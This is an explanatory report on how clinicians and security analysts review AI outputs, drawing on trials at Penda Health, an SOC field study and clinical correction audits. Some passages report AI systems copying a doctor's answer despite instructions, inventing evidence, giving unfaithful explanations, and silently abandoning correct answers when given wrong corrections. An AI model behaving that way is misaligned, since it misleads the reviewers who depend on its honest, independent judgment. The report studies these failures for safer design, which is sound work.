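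A trial with a much more reliable AI also found no clear advantage in having doctors decide first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. They had instructed GPT-4 to analyze each case independently, then present its own diagnoses alongside the doctor's, noting the disagreements and critiquing each. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases.

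| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between 82% and 85% could easily be due to chance. Doctors who saw the AI first did score 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient, a statistically significant difference. They were also about a minute faster per case, but that could also be due to chance.

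The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI's analysis. Some of their improvement may therefore have come from reviewing the case a second time, which might have helped even without AI. The researchers also planted no errors, so the trial measures how much a good AI helps and provides little evidence of how often doctors catch a bad answer. Even so, after doctors saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases and rose in 52.

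The collaborative format may also have helped. The earlier trial of 50 physicians used the same cases, and access to ordinary GPT-4 made almost no difference. But doctors had become more familiar with the technology between the two trials. The preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), reports that 32% of the earlier participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% of the later ones.

The trial's most useful finding for designers is that the doctor's answers evidently influenced the AI's analysis. Doctors who answered first pasted their diagnoses into the system along with the case. The model had instructions to analyze the case before considering those diagnoses, but in a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of them 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% of the time when it had not. A doctor may therefore take the AI's agreement as confirmation when the AI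 has partly copied the doctor's answer. To prevent this, the software should obtain the AI's analysis before giving it the doctor's, whether the doctor sees the AI's analysis before or after answering.

Evidence from other studies doesn't favor a strict sequence. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI, which found that considering the AI's output alongside the clinician's own assessment worked better than handing a case from one to the other. The best reasons to ask for a first answer are that it allows measurement and, as Schlicker and colleagues suggest, may help clinicians keep their skills. Neither reason requires a first answer in every case.

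### Explanations

An explanation could help a reviewer notice that an AI has relied on the wrong evidence. For example, a tool that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray might highlight the part of the image that most influenced its diagnosis. A highlight on the patient's shoulder would be a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

In the best-known test of visual explanations, a randomized experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues had clinicians diagnose patients from written cases. According to a summary by Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI advice made the clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

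A written explanation can even make a wrong answer more convincing. Bokov and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues, in which an LLM's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. An LLM's stated reasoning also may not describe how it reached the answer, so a reviewer can't confirm the answer just by finding the reasoning coherent. In other research that Bokov and colleagues cite, models' answers depended on information that was missing from their stated reasoning.

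In interviews described in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, clinical professionals nevertheless regarded explanations as essential to trust, particularly when they disagreed with the AI. But more trust helps only when the AI's output is correct. Hospitals testing explanations should compare how often reviewers accept wrong outputs when they see an explanation and when they don't. A survey of whether reviewers found the explanations helpful would not measure this.

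Explanations probably help most when a reviewer can check them against evidence independent of the AI faster than they could redo the task. For example, a doctor can check "This drug interacts with the warfarin prescribed in March" against one line of the record, but would have to repeat the diagnosis to check "The overall picture suggests an infection."

### Evidence in a form that analysts can check

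A field study in a large university's SOC shows how much the form of the evidence matters to security analysts. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), researchers spent 14 months there, and two of them worked shifts as junior analysts. Analysts spent little of their time on each alert judging it, and far more looking up whether an outside address was known to be malicious, which internal computer had contacted it and who owned that computer. Each lookup used a different system, and analysts copied the result of one into the next.

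The researchers built an LLM agent, called the Companion, to do these lookups and draft the report in the format the analysts already used. It chooses from a fixed list of read-only lookups, so it cannot close a ticket (the SOC's record of an alert), disable an account or change anything else. A failed investigation therefore wastes time but does no direct damage.

The first version presented its lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not rely on it, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. Their caution was reasonable, since an LLM can invent a result that looks just like a real one. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each source's page to the draft. The model cannot produce these images, so an analyst can see at a glance that a reputation service flagged an address.

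Analysts other than the two researchers used the Companion on three tickets in the four weeks before this change and on 105 in the following nine weeks. The screenshots probably account for some of the growth, but the study can't isolate their effect because analysts also learned to write their own instructions for the Companion and the researchers offered a new report layout.

Analysts reused at least part of the Companion's text in 98 of the 108 tickets (91%). They were willing to put their names to its work, which is a good sign that they trusted it. But nobody independently checked whether the verdicts were right. If the Companion had called an attack harmless and the analyst had agreed, the reused text would still have counted towards the 91%. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the Companion's reasoning had influenced the analysts, so they were not independent judges of its accuracy.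 The analysts also chose which tickets to give it.

Analysts can reuse more of an AI draft even when its accuracy has not changed. The new layout did not change how the Companion investigated, but the median similarity between its draft and the analyst's final report was 94% with the new layout, compared with 70% with the original. Only 15 tickets used the new layout, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but analysts did keep more of a draft when it looked the way they wanted.

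The verdicts are more informative than the text. The published counts imply the following:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst's final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | Harmless in all 38 |
| Uncertain | 40 | Harmless in 26, uncertain in 12, malicious in 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | Malicious in 22, uncertain in 1, harmless in 7 |

Analysts brought useful local knowledge to their reviews rather than just approving what they were given. Of the 26 uncertain tickets that they closed as harmless, 15 concerned a service that makes a computer reachable from outside the network. The Companion flagged such connections as suspicious, but the analysts knew that students at the university often set them up.

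The top row is more worrying because an error on those tickets would hide an attack. Either the Companion was right all 38 times or the analysts missed its errors, and the study does not show which.

The errors that were found show the limits of screenshots. In one case, an alert's background documentation mentioned a malware sample, and the Companion reported it as if it had been on the computer under investigation. The Companion also looked the sample up, but a screenshot of that lookup would have been real but irrelevant. In another case, it named a suspicious web address that wasn't in the alert or any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address came from.

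A screenshot proves that a source returned a result, but an analyst still has to judge whether the Companion looked up the right thing and whether the result supports the conclusion. Software could make invented details easier to spot by linking each detail in the draft to the lookup that produced it and marking any that have no link.

The three analysts who used the Companion most estimated that it saved them about 30% to 50% of their time. One said it left more time to examine tickets in depth and, towards the end of the study, said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The SOC had no recorded times for tickets handled without the Companion to compare with the analysts' estimates. It is also unclear whether they saved only copying time or some checking time as well.

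### Interrupting only when needed

Reviewers have limited attention, so another approach is to interrupt them only for serious problems. Penda Health, the Kenyan network in the review of 1,469 records, took this approach when it replaced its original tool, which clinicians had to click for advice and used in only about 60% of visits. The new version of AI Consult, introduced in 2025, checks every visit automatically.

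Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain how it works. Whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs, GPT-4o reads what is there so far and returns one of three signals:

- A green tick means that it found no problem.
- A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore.
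- A red pop-up means a possible safety problem. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing, but can then keep the plan or change it.

AI Consult reverses the usual order of review. The clinician decides first, the AI checks the decision, and the clinician then judges whether the AI's objection is sound.

Penda had to adjust the timing and thresholds repeatedly. At first it ran the checks when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and felt uncomfortable going back on it. Early tests also produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. Penda relaxed that threshold but kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure. It added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

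To test AI Consult, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to it. For the rest, it ran silently and logged the signals it would have shown. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had used AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Based on the published figures, diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

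These results come from the main study period, which followed a month when the alerts had much less effect. At first, clinicians who could see the red alerts left them unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as clinicians who could not see them. Penda then appointed experienced colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how their rates compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who could not.

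A target like this rewards staff for agreeing with the AI, even when it is wrong. Before starting the campaign, Penda had reviewed its red alerts and found them generally sound. A clinic that skipped this review could train its staff to follow incorrect alerts, a form of automation bias.

The physicians' ratings also show how much each signal was worth. The table includes visits in which the tool ran silently.

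| Final signal | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colors track the risk of error, but physicians still judged a third of the treatments with a green signal to be wrong. A clinician who reads the tick as approval could miss many problems. A neutral message such as "check complete" would show that clinicians can move on but would not suggest that the plan is correct.

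The error rates warrant some caution. Physicians who rated the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The raters also saw only the documentation, so a more complete note could earn a better rating even if the patient received the same care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

### Why better decisions may not show in patients' outcomes

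A later randomized trial at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether AI Consult affected patient outcomes. The main analysis covered 9,347 patients of 103 clinicians. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The direction of the difference probably changed because patients with and without AI were spread unevenly across the clinics. For example, one clinic contributed 585 patients without AI and 90 with it. The uncertainty ranged from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish that AI raised or lowered the odds of failure.

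Expert reviewers did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans as more appropriate when clinicians had AI Consult. Such an improvement might not show up within 14 days for several reasons. One of the researchers explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician decides. Better treatment of high blood pressure may prevent a stroke years later, but it will hardly affect how a patient feels in two weeks. Recovery also depends on things a clinician doesn't control, such as whether the patient takes the medicine.

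Failures were also too rare for the trial to reliably detect a modest benefit. Even if clinicians' errors caused half of all treatment failures and AI Consult prevented 13% of those, the failure rate would fall only from 2.0% to 1.87%, or about six fewer failures among the 4,693 patients in the AI group. Chance alone would typically make two groups of this size differ by about 14 failures. The researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospitalization and death.

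The notes may have improved more than the care did. The trial found no clear improvement in the correct use of antibiotics or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure, although the antibiotic comparison included only 315 patients. On this evidence, Penda can say that AI Consult improves records and probably some decisions, but not that it makes patients healthier. The tool is cheap to run, at about four cents per patient for the LLM, and antibiotic costs were about 15 cents lower with AI.

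Clinicians also left much of the good advice unused, even though the pop-up ensured that they saw the warnings. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and considered 918 safe and appropriate and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged their response unjustified in 716 cases.

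### The effort of correcting

People may notice an error but not correct it if doing so is too much work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer AI errors when corrections took more effort.

The SOC study is consistent with this pattern but did not test it. Analysts seldom repaired a draft in detail. They kept nearly all of the wording in 59 of the 108 tickets and sent the Companion a follow-up message in only 17. Their most common edit was to delete the draft's recommendation, which takes seconds. Some of those drafts may have needed no other change, but analysts may also have found detailed corrections too much trouble.

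AI Consult's first trigger point had a similar problem, because the warning came so late that correcting the plan meant contradicting what the clinician had just told the patient. Moving the check earlier made the same correction easier without changing the tool's advice. Dismissing a red alert still takes less work than acting on it, because acting on it means revising the plan.

A designer can check whether a tool makes it easier to accept an output than to correct it by counting the steps each takes. If a doctor can sign a drafted note with one click but must open two other screens to change a wrong dose, the design makes it easier to leave the error in place. Putting the source and an editable field beside each important statement would narrow the gap. Making acceptance slower would also narrow it, but would add time to every output, right or wrong. Ten extra seconds on each of 1,000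 outputs adds up to nearly three hours.

### Showing how confident the AI is

A confidence score alone doesn't show how much harm each mistake would do. An alert with a 20% chance of being an attack is probably harmless, but closing it may still be a bad decision.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose showing analysts a recommendation that takes these costs into account. They use the same two costs as the detection threshold described earlier, $c_{FP}$ for a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ for a missed attack, but apply them to one alert's chance $p$ of being real. Escalation is cheaper when

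$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating an alert is 1/11, or about 9%. Closing an alert with a 20% chance of being an attack would then have an expected harm of 2 units (0.2 × 10), compared with 0.8 (0.8 × 1) for escalating it. An analyst who sees only "20%" might close the alert, but adding "escalate above 9%" makes it clear that the alert should be escalated.

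Chowdhury and Tanvir compared three displays on a public set of network traffic. One showed only the predicted label, another the raw confidence score, and their own added a corrected score, an uncertainty level and a recommendation. They report that the raw score led to many more missed attacks and that their display greatly reduced the total cost of errors.

No analysts took part, however. The simulation assumes that an analyst who sees only the label escalates alerts scored at 50% or more, while one who sees the raw score escalates only those scored at 70% or more. Raising the threshold can never reduce the number of missed attacks, so the poor result for raw scores follows from this assumption. The recommended display does well largely because its simulated analyst escalates everything above about 9%. The uncertainty level makes no difference because it triggers escalation for scores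 between 45% and 55%, which the 9% rule already covers. The formula is sound, but the simulation doesn't test whether real analysts would follow the recommendation.

Evidence from radiologists suggests that people are not very good at combining an AI's confidence with their own. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, a researcher at Harvard, about a study of 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but its help did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its answers too little weight. It helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident. Uncertain AI advice made their performance worse.

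Rajpurkar proposes showing AI advice only to clinicians who are unsure. This would spare confident clinicians a distraction, but it relies on people knowing when they need help. In the heart-sound trial, participants who decided first grew less confident even though their unaided accuracy held steady. Under Rajpurkar's rule, they would have asked for more advice while the AI was failing. A hospital that adopts the rule would need another way to detect a malfunction, such as tracking how often the AI agrees with clinicians' first answers.

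A reviewer can also delete an AI's warning about uncertainty before the next person sees it. In the SOC study, analysts deleted the Companion's uncertainty warnings from 26 of the 108 reports. They often had good reason, because they had information that the Companion lacked. But a senior analyst who reopened one of those tickets after an attack would not see the warning in the report. Software can avoid this by storing the AI's original verdict and confidence separately from the text that the analyst edits.

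## Writing a correction the system can use

A reviewer who finds a wrong output can reject it, edit it, replace it or tell the system what was wrong. All four can keep the error from reaching the patient or the network, but they give the AI and colleagues very different amounts of information. This matters most when the AI will keep working on the same case, such as when it advises on a hospital patient every day until discharge.

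### What each response leaves behind

Suppose an AI drafts a discharge letter with twice the right dose of a heart drug.

| Reviewer's response | What the record shows | What the system could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the draft | Someone refused it | Something was wrong, but not what |
| Edit the dose | The old dose and the new one | The right dose for this patient, but not the reason for it |
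| Write a new letter | Two letters that differ in many places | Very little, because most of the differences may be matters of style |
| Explain the error | The wrong dose, the right dose and the reason | What to change, and in which other cases the same reason applies |

An LLM does not change when a reviewer corrects it. It can use the correction for the rest of the case if the software adds the correction to the text the model reads. It can use the correction in later cases only if the software stores it or a developer changes the system. If none of these things happens, the tool will repeat the error, however well the reviewer explains it.

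Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, which sorts emails that employees report as suspicious and some other alerts, separates correcting an alert from teaching the agent. An analyst who disagrees with the agent can change the alert's classification and type a reason. By default, the software keeps the reason only for auditing, so the agent will handle the next similar email as before. If the analyst chooses to teach the agent, the software turns the comment into a general lesson, shows a preview and checks for conflicts with earlier feedback. The agent then uses the saved lesson as evidence when similar emails arrive, unless an administrator rejects it. Teaching works only for email alerts, so correcting a cloud or identity alert affects only that alert.

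Microsoft advises analysts to be specific. If a comment says that file-sharing emails should come only from "authorized providers", the agent has nothing to check. Naming the provider's domain fixes this. A comment can also be too broad. For example, "Mass internal emails with attachments are phishing" would lead the agent to flag many harmless messages.

### Testing four kinds of feedback

The best evidence on what a correction should contain comes from *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026), an audit of clinical AI. The audit replayed 300 cases in stages, using a procedure called ClinTraj. The cases were 96 heart patients at a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from a database of US hospital records called MIMIC-IV, and 108 teaching cases from a public benchmark called ASCENT. At each stage, the AI saw only the test results and other findings available by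 then. It recommended tests and treatment and advised whether the patient should stay in hospital.

A correct final diagnosis often followed unsafe advice. Among runs on the Chinese cases that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55% (95% confidence interval 43% to 67%) included at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The most common failure was omitting an urgent action.

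To test corrections, the researchers froze each case at the first error that an AI judge had found. The same AI system then continued from that point through the next two stages, four separate times, with different feedback:

- No feedback.
- A bare rejection, which told the AI that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider.
- A structured correction, with the problem, the right action, the reason, acceptable next steps and any false facts to withdraw.
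- The same correction written as ordinary prose.

This produced 508 errors with four continuations each. Physicians rated a random sample of 150, with 50 from each source. Three raters with clinical backgrounds assessed each one without knowing which feedback the AI had received, and senior physicians settled large disagreements.

### What happened to 100 errors

| Per 100 errors (95% confidence interval) | No feedback | Bare rejection | Structured correction |
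|---|---|---|---|
| Error gone at the next stage | 24 (17–32) | 25 (18–33) | 74 (65–81) |
| New, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem within two stages | 16 | 20 (14–28) | 30 (23–39) |

Rejecting an answer without explanation fixed hardly any more errors than giving no feedback. About a quarter of errors disappeared either way, perhaps because new test results arrived, so a hospital should not credit those fixes to the reviewer. This fits the earlier finding that alert-triage agents rarely improved their decisions by reviewing them on their own.

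The structured correction repaired about 49 more errors per 100 than a bare rejection (39 to 59). Across the three sets of cases, its repair rates were 67% to 79%, compared with 16% to 32% for a bare rejection. Corrections written in prose worked equally well, repairing 73 errors per 100, so reviewers can use ordinary sentences if they include the same content.

Not every repaired error led to safe advice afterwards. After 100 structured corrections:

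- 40 cases recovered safely. The error was gone, the AI's decision was at least defensible, and no new unsafe problem appeared within two stages.
- 21 were repaired but then had a new unsafe problem.
- 13 were repaired, but the AI's decision was still not defensible.
- 26 were not repaired.

At the next stage, 56 of the 100 cases looked like safe recoveries, but about 16 of those no longer qualified one stage later. A reviewer who checks only the AI's next answer will therefore think corrections work better than they do.

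Corrections still produced at least 25 more safe recoveries per 100 cases than bare rejections did. Only 15 in 100 cases looked safe at the stage after a bare rejection, so at most 15 can have recovered safely over two stages. Corrections also led to about 10 more cases per 100 with new unsafe problems, although the interval for that difference is wide (2 to 19).

The audit did not test the parts of a correction separately, but a small experiment outside medicine did. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had two LLMs play 50 simple text games, in which a program rejected any plan containing an impossible move. With only an error message, the better model won 14 games. It won 18 when the feedback identified the faulty move, and 36 when the feedback also listed moves that were possible. Here too, feedback in prose worked about as well as feedback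 in labelled fields. If the same holds in medicine, a busy reviewer should prioritize stating the right action. But clinical corrections are harder to write, because nobody can give the AI a complete list of acceptable treatments.

### Why corrected cases went wrong again

Chen and colleagues suggest that corrections become outdated because the AI continues to follow them after the evidence behind them has changed. For example, a doctor might tell the AI on Monday to withhold a blood thinner because the patient is bleeding. By Wednesday the bleeding has stopped and the patient needs the drug, but the AI still advises against it.

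Their evidence is that claims unsupported by the latest findings made up 21% of new unsafe problems after a structured correction and 13% after a bare rejection. If each affected case had one new problem, about 6 cases per 100 had such a claim after a correction and 3 after a rejection. Stale corrections would then explain only about a third of the extra problems, and only if the additional unsupported claims came from the corrections.

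Faulty corrections could explain some of the rest. An AI model wrote the corrections, and the raters judged 72% of them clinically valid and found that 9% introduced a new risk. Chen and colleagues consider this too rare to explain much of the new harm, but 9 risky corrections per 100 is not small beside a total increase of about 10 cases per 100. It would help to know how often the AI acted on those risks.

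A revision can leave feedback unaddressed, and it can also damage parts of the answer that were right. *Seq@K* (2026) examined 842 revisions that AI agents made after feedback. Only 44% addressed all of the feedback, while 34% addressed some of it and 22% addressed none. Some revisions that addressed all of it still failed because they broke something that had been correct. A reviewer should therefore reread the whole output after asking for a change.

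The audit replayed existing patient records, which limits what it can show about real care. The patients' doctors had already decided which tests to do, so if a correction called for a scan they never ordered, no result could arrive and the AI could not benefit from good advice. Bad advice could not affect the patients either, because the treatment in the record was the one their doctors gave. The ratings therefore describe only how dangerous the AI's advice looked, over just two further stages.

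Data rules barred the researchers from running commercial models on MIMIC-IV, and they ran only smaller, self-hosted models on both MIMIC-IV and ASCENT. A hospital using a stronger model might see fewer errors and different responses to correction.

### How much the ratings depend on the rater

Physicians often disagree about whether an AI decision needs correcting. In a separate pilot, Chen and colleagues asked ten raters to judge the same 50 suspected errors. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the raters' agreement was 0.28 on whether there was an error, 0.16 on whether it could cause moderate or severe harm, and 0.04 on whether the decision was unacceptable.

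The AI judge rated 50% of all the decisions it assessed as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the physicians. The physicians gave a lower harm rating to 71% of the decisions the AI judge had rated severe.

An AI judge chose the errors in the correction experiment, and physicians confirmed an error in only 84 of the 150 cases. Among those 84, the repair rate was 54 percentage points higher with structured corrections than with bare rejections, so the main result holds. Ignoring the sampling weights, the overall figures imply an advantage of about 42 points in the other 66 cases. The AI systems apparently changed their advice almost as readily when physicians had not confirmed an error.

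An AI judge is also a poor way to check whether a correction worked. On the Chinese cases, it estimated that structured corrections repaired 86% of errors and were followed by new unsafe problems in 45%, compared with physicians' figures of 74% and 28%.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in AI answers to difficult questions, for example by deleting a crucial detail, and had two models revise the answers with and without feedback. Feedback raised the repair rate from 86% to 96% for the stronger model and from 43% to 78% for the weaker one. They then showed an AI judge the pairs in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, and asked which was better. The judge chose the repaired answer 81% of the time for the weaker model's revisions but only 55% for the stronger model's. Errors that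 a strong model cannot fix without feedback are evidently also hard for an AI judge to notice.

### When the reviewer is wrong

A correction can also steer an AI away from the right answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this with 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models in 21 configurations. Each model listed possible diagnoses and next steps, first alone and then after seeing a clinician's list. The expert list included the right diagnosis, while the misleading list left it out and recommended steps an inexperienced doctor might plausibly take. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis and not to copy the clinician.

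Expert input raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by 20 percentage points on average, and misleading input lowered it by 5. These effects aren't directly comparable, because the expert list included the right diagnosis, so a model could improve just by copying it, while the misleading list only left it out. Misleading input lowered GPT-4o's share by 30 points but had almost no effect on Gemini 3 Pro's.

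Clinicians had rated 246 of the misleading next steps by how much harm they could cause. Over 20 runs of each case, the average model repeated 58% of the mildly harmful steps and 32% of the potentially fatal ones at least once. It repeated only 5% of the potentially fatal steps in more than half of the runs. A hospital could therefore run the model several times and keep only the advice that recurs, although this filter also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps.

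Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician dispute each model's final diagnosis, arguing for the right diagnosis when the model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one when the model was right.

| Model | Accepted a right correction | Accepted a wrong correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3-80B with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

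These models are no longer the newest, but the trade-off is still relevant. Suppose a reviewer and the AI disagree on 100 cases, and one of them is right each time. If the reviewer is right in 80, GPT-4o would end up with the right diagnosis in about 81 and GPT-5 with reasoning in about 40. If the reviewer is right in only 20, GPT-4o would be right in about 22 and GPT-5 with reasoning in about 80. A reviewer can still override a model that rarely changes its answer, but if a model nearly always switches to the reviewer's answer, its agreement is almost useless as a second opinion.

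A correction is more persuasive when it comes with a reason, whether or not the correction is right. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, two of them from 2026, on 308 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o corrected 58% of its errors when a user claiming to be a medical student gave the right answer with a valid explanation, but only 36% when a user claiming to be a specialist gave the right answer with no explanation. However, invented explanations for wrong answers made the models abandon about 30% of their right answers.

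Giving a reason for a correction can make a system more or less likely to accept it, depending on the model. In the study by Lopez and colleagues, adding a supporting argument to a wrong correction raised GPT-5's acceptance from 17% to 46% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 74% to 43%. A team should try both right and wrong corrections on its own model before deciding how far to trust the model's agreement.

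A wrong correction can leave no trace in the AI's explanation. In the small imaging test by Roy and colleagues, three other models, like Claude Opus 5, gave up right answers after reading a false finding attributed to a radiologist. These three gave up 86% to 89% of their right answers. The models' explanations almost never mentioned a conflict. In one case, the AI first described the normal upward curve of the diaphragm, the muscle below the lungs. After reading the false finding, it reported that the curve was gone and that it agreed with the radiologist. A colleague who saw only the second explanation would think that two readers had independently reached the same conclusion. This is another reason for software to keep the AI's original answer along with the correction.

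A reviewer who is unsure of a correction should say so. Lopez and colleagues added one sentence to the clinician's input saying that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning. In the three models they tested, this recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. It also made the models much less likely to repeat harmful steps consistently, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous ones, so reviewers should not count on the AI to catch a dangerous suggestion.

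### A correction template

These findings suggest a correction with five parts: the problem, the right action, the reason, the evidence relied on and when to recheck the correction. The ClinTraj audit tested the first three together. The last two are untested additions. Listing the evidence is intended to help colleagues spot a wrong correction, and saying when to recheck is intended to keep a right one from becoming outdated.

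Both examples below are invented. The evidence for the template comes from clinical cases and a text game, so using it to correct an agent that triages security alerts is an extrapolation.

| Part | Clinical case: the AI recommends sending home a patient with chest pain | Security alert: the AI closes an alert about a new email-forwarding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The plan relies on one normal troponin test (a blood test for heart damage), taken about an hour after the pain began. | The agent treated the rule as harmless because the user's own account created it. |
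| Right action | Keep the patient on a heart monitor. Repeat the ECG and troponin at 12:20. | Reopen and escalate the alert. Turn off the rule and sign the account out everywhere. |
| Reason | Troponin can still be normal this early in a heart attack. I am confident that discharge is premature, but not that this is a heart attack. | The rule sends invoices to an outside address, and someone created it just after an unusual sign-in. An attacker may have taken over the account. I am fairly sure. |
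| Evidence relied on | Pain began at 08:15. ECG at 09:10 and troponin at 09:20, both normal. | Sign-in from an unfamiliar address at 10:42. Rule created at 10:46. The user has not yet answered our call. |
| When to recheck | When the second troponin result arrives, or immediately if the pain returns. If the repeat tests are normal, discharge may be appropriate. | When the user answers, or when the network team identifies the address. If the user had a good reason for the rule, close the alert. |

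Both corrections include a recheck line because they will soon be out of date. If the second troponin is high, the patient needs treatment for a heart attack, and "keep on a monitor" is no longer enough. If it is normal, still following the correction could keep a healthy person in hospital. Software could show the correction again when the named result arrives and prompt the reviewer to renew, change or withdraw it.

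The evidence line lets a colleague check the correction without repeating the whole investigation. In security, it should point to records an attacker would find hard to change, such as sign-in logs, rather than to the wording of a suspicious email.

Writing all this takes time, and people correct fewer errors when correcting takes more effort. If a correction takes one minute longer than a bare rejection, 100 corrections take 100 extra minutes. At the audit's rates, they repair 49 more errors than bare rejections would, so each additional repair takes about two extra minutes. The extra time is worthwhile for a hospital patient whose care the AI will advise on again tomorrow, but not for a finished letter that the AI will never see again, where the reviewer can simply fix the dose. Software can reduce the effort by filling in the times and test results, leaving the reviewer to write the problem,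 the action and the reason.

An analyst should be even more careful before saving a correction as a lesson for later alerts. The forwarding-rule correction depends on one sign-in to one account. Saved as a general lesson, "forwarding rules mean an account takeover" would send the security team an alert about every employee who forwards their own mail. A narrower lesson could cover rules that send mail outside the organization and were created within minutes of a sign-in from an unfamiliar address. Even that lesson needs a recheck date, because harmless sign-ins could come from unfamiliar addresses if the company adds a new network.

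## Reporting an error so that others can learn from it

Before anyone can fix a faulty system, someone has to tell the people who run or build it, with enough detail for them to find the cause. A case that did not involve AI shows how much one report can achieve. The *Patient Newsletter* (2025) of the Patient Safety Authority, a Pennsylvania state agency that collects safety reports from hospitals, describes a nurse who noticed on a Sunday night that her pager was not receiving heart-monitor alarms. She sent test pages to her colleagues and found that none of their pagers worked either. The fault affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had noticed it. Engineers restarted the system, and the alarms were working again by 12:30 a.m.

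### Where a clinical report goes

Suppose an AI tool drafts a discharge summary for a man with mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The cardiologist's notes shorten this to "MS", which the tool expands to "multiple sclerosis". A hospital doctor signs the summary, and two days later the man's GP spots the mistake and phones the hospital. In the discharge-summary trial described earlier, doctors missed wrong expansions of abbreviations more often than any other kind of error. The hospital doctor can now report the mistake in up to five places.

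*AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), suggests putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in the tool as an early warning. Pressing one takes a second, so people may use them for small oddities that they would never write up. But a thumbs-down doesn't explain what was wrong, and the buttons are easy to forget once the summary has left the tool.

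Hospital staff already use a safety-reporting system to report falls and medication errors. Duke Health has added a flag to mark reports that involve AI. When someone uses the flag, a clinician who understands AI and a monitor from the AI governance team join the normal review. They look for the cause with the tool's clinical owner and model owner, the two people accountable for the tool. The clinician records the severity, the cause and the planned remedy, even if nobody was harmed. A separate inbox takes complaints that are not about safety, such as a tool that fits badly into the working day.

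MedStar Health, another US hospital group, has a similar option in its reporting system. Raj Ratwani, who directs its human factors center, calls the option "a weak solution" in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), because staff may notice a problem and blame something other than the AI. He still thinks hospitals need one while they develop regular tests of their tools.

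If the hospital bought the tool, usually only **the vendor** can change the model, and it may have heard of the same error from other customers. Joyce and colleagues recommend agreeing on a reporting route in advance and having the tool's owner at the hospital take part in the investigation. A vendor whose contract leaves all liability with the hospital has less reason to act quickly.

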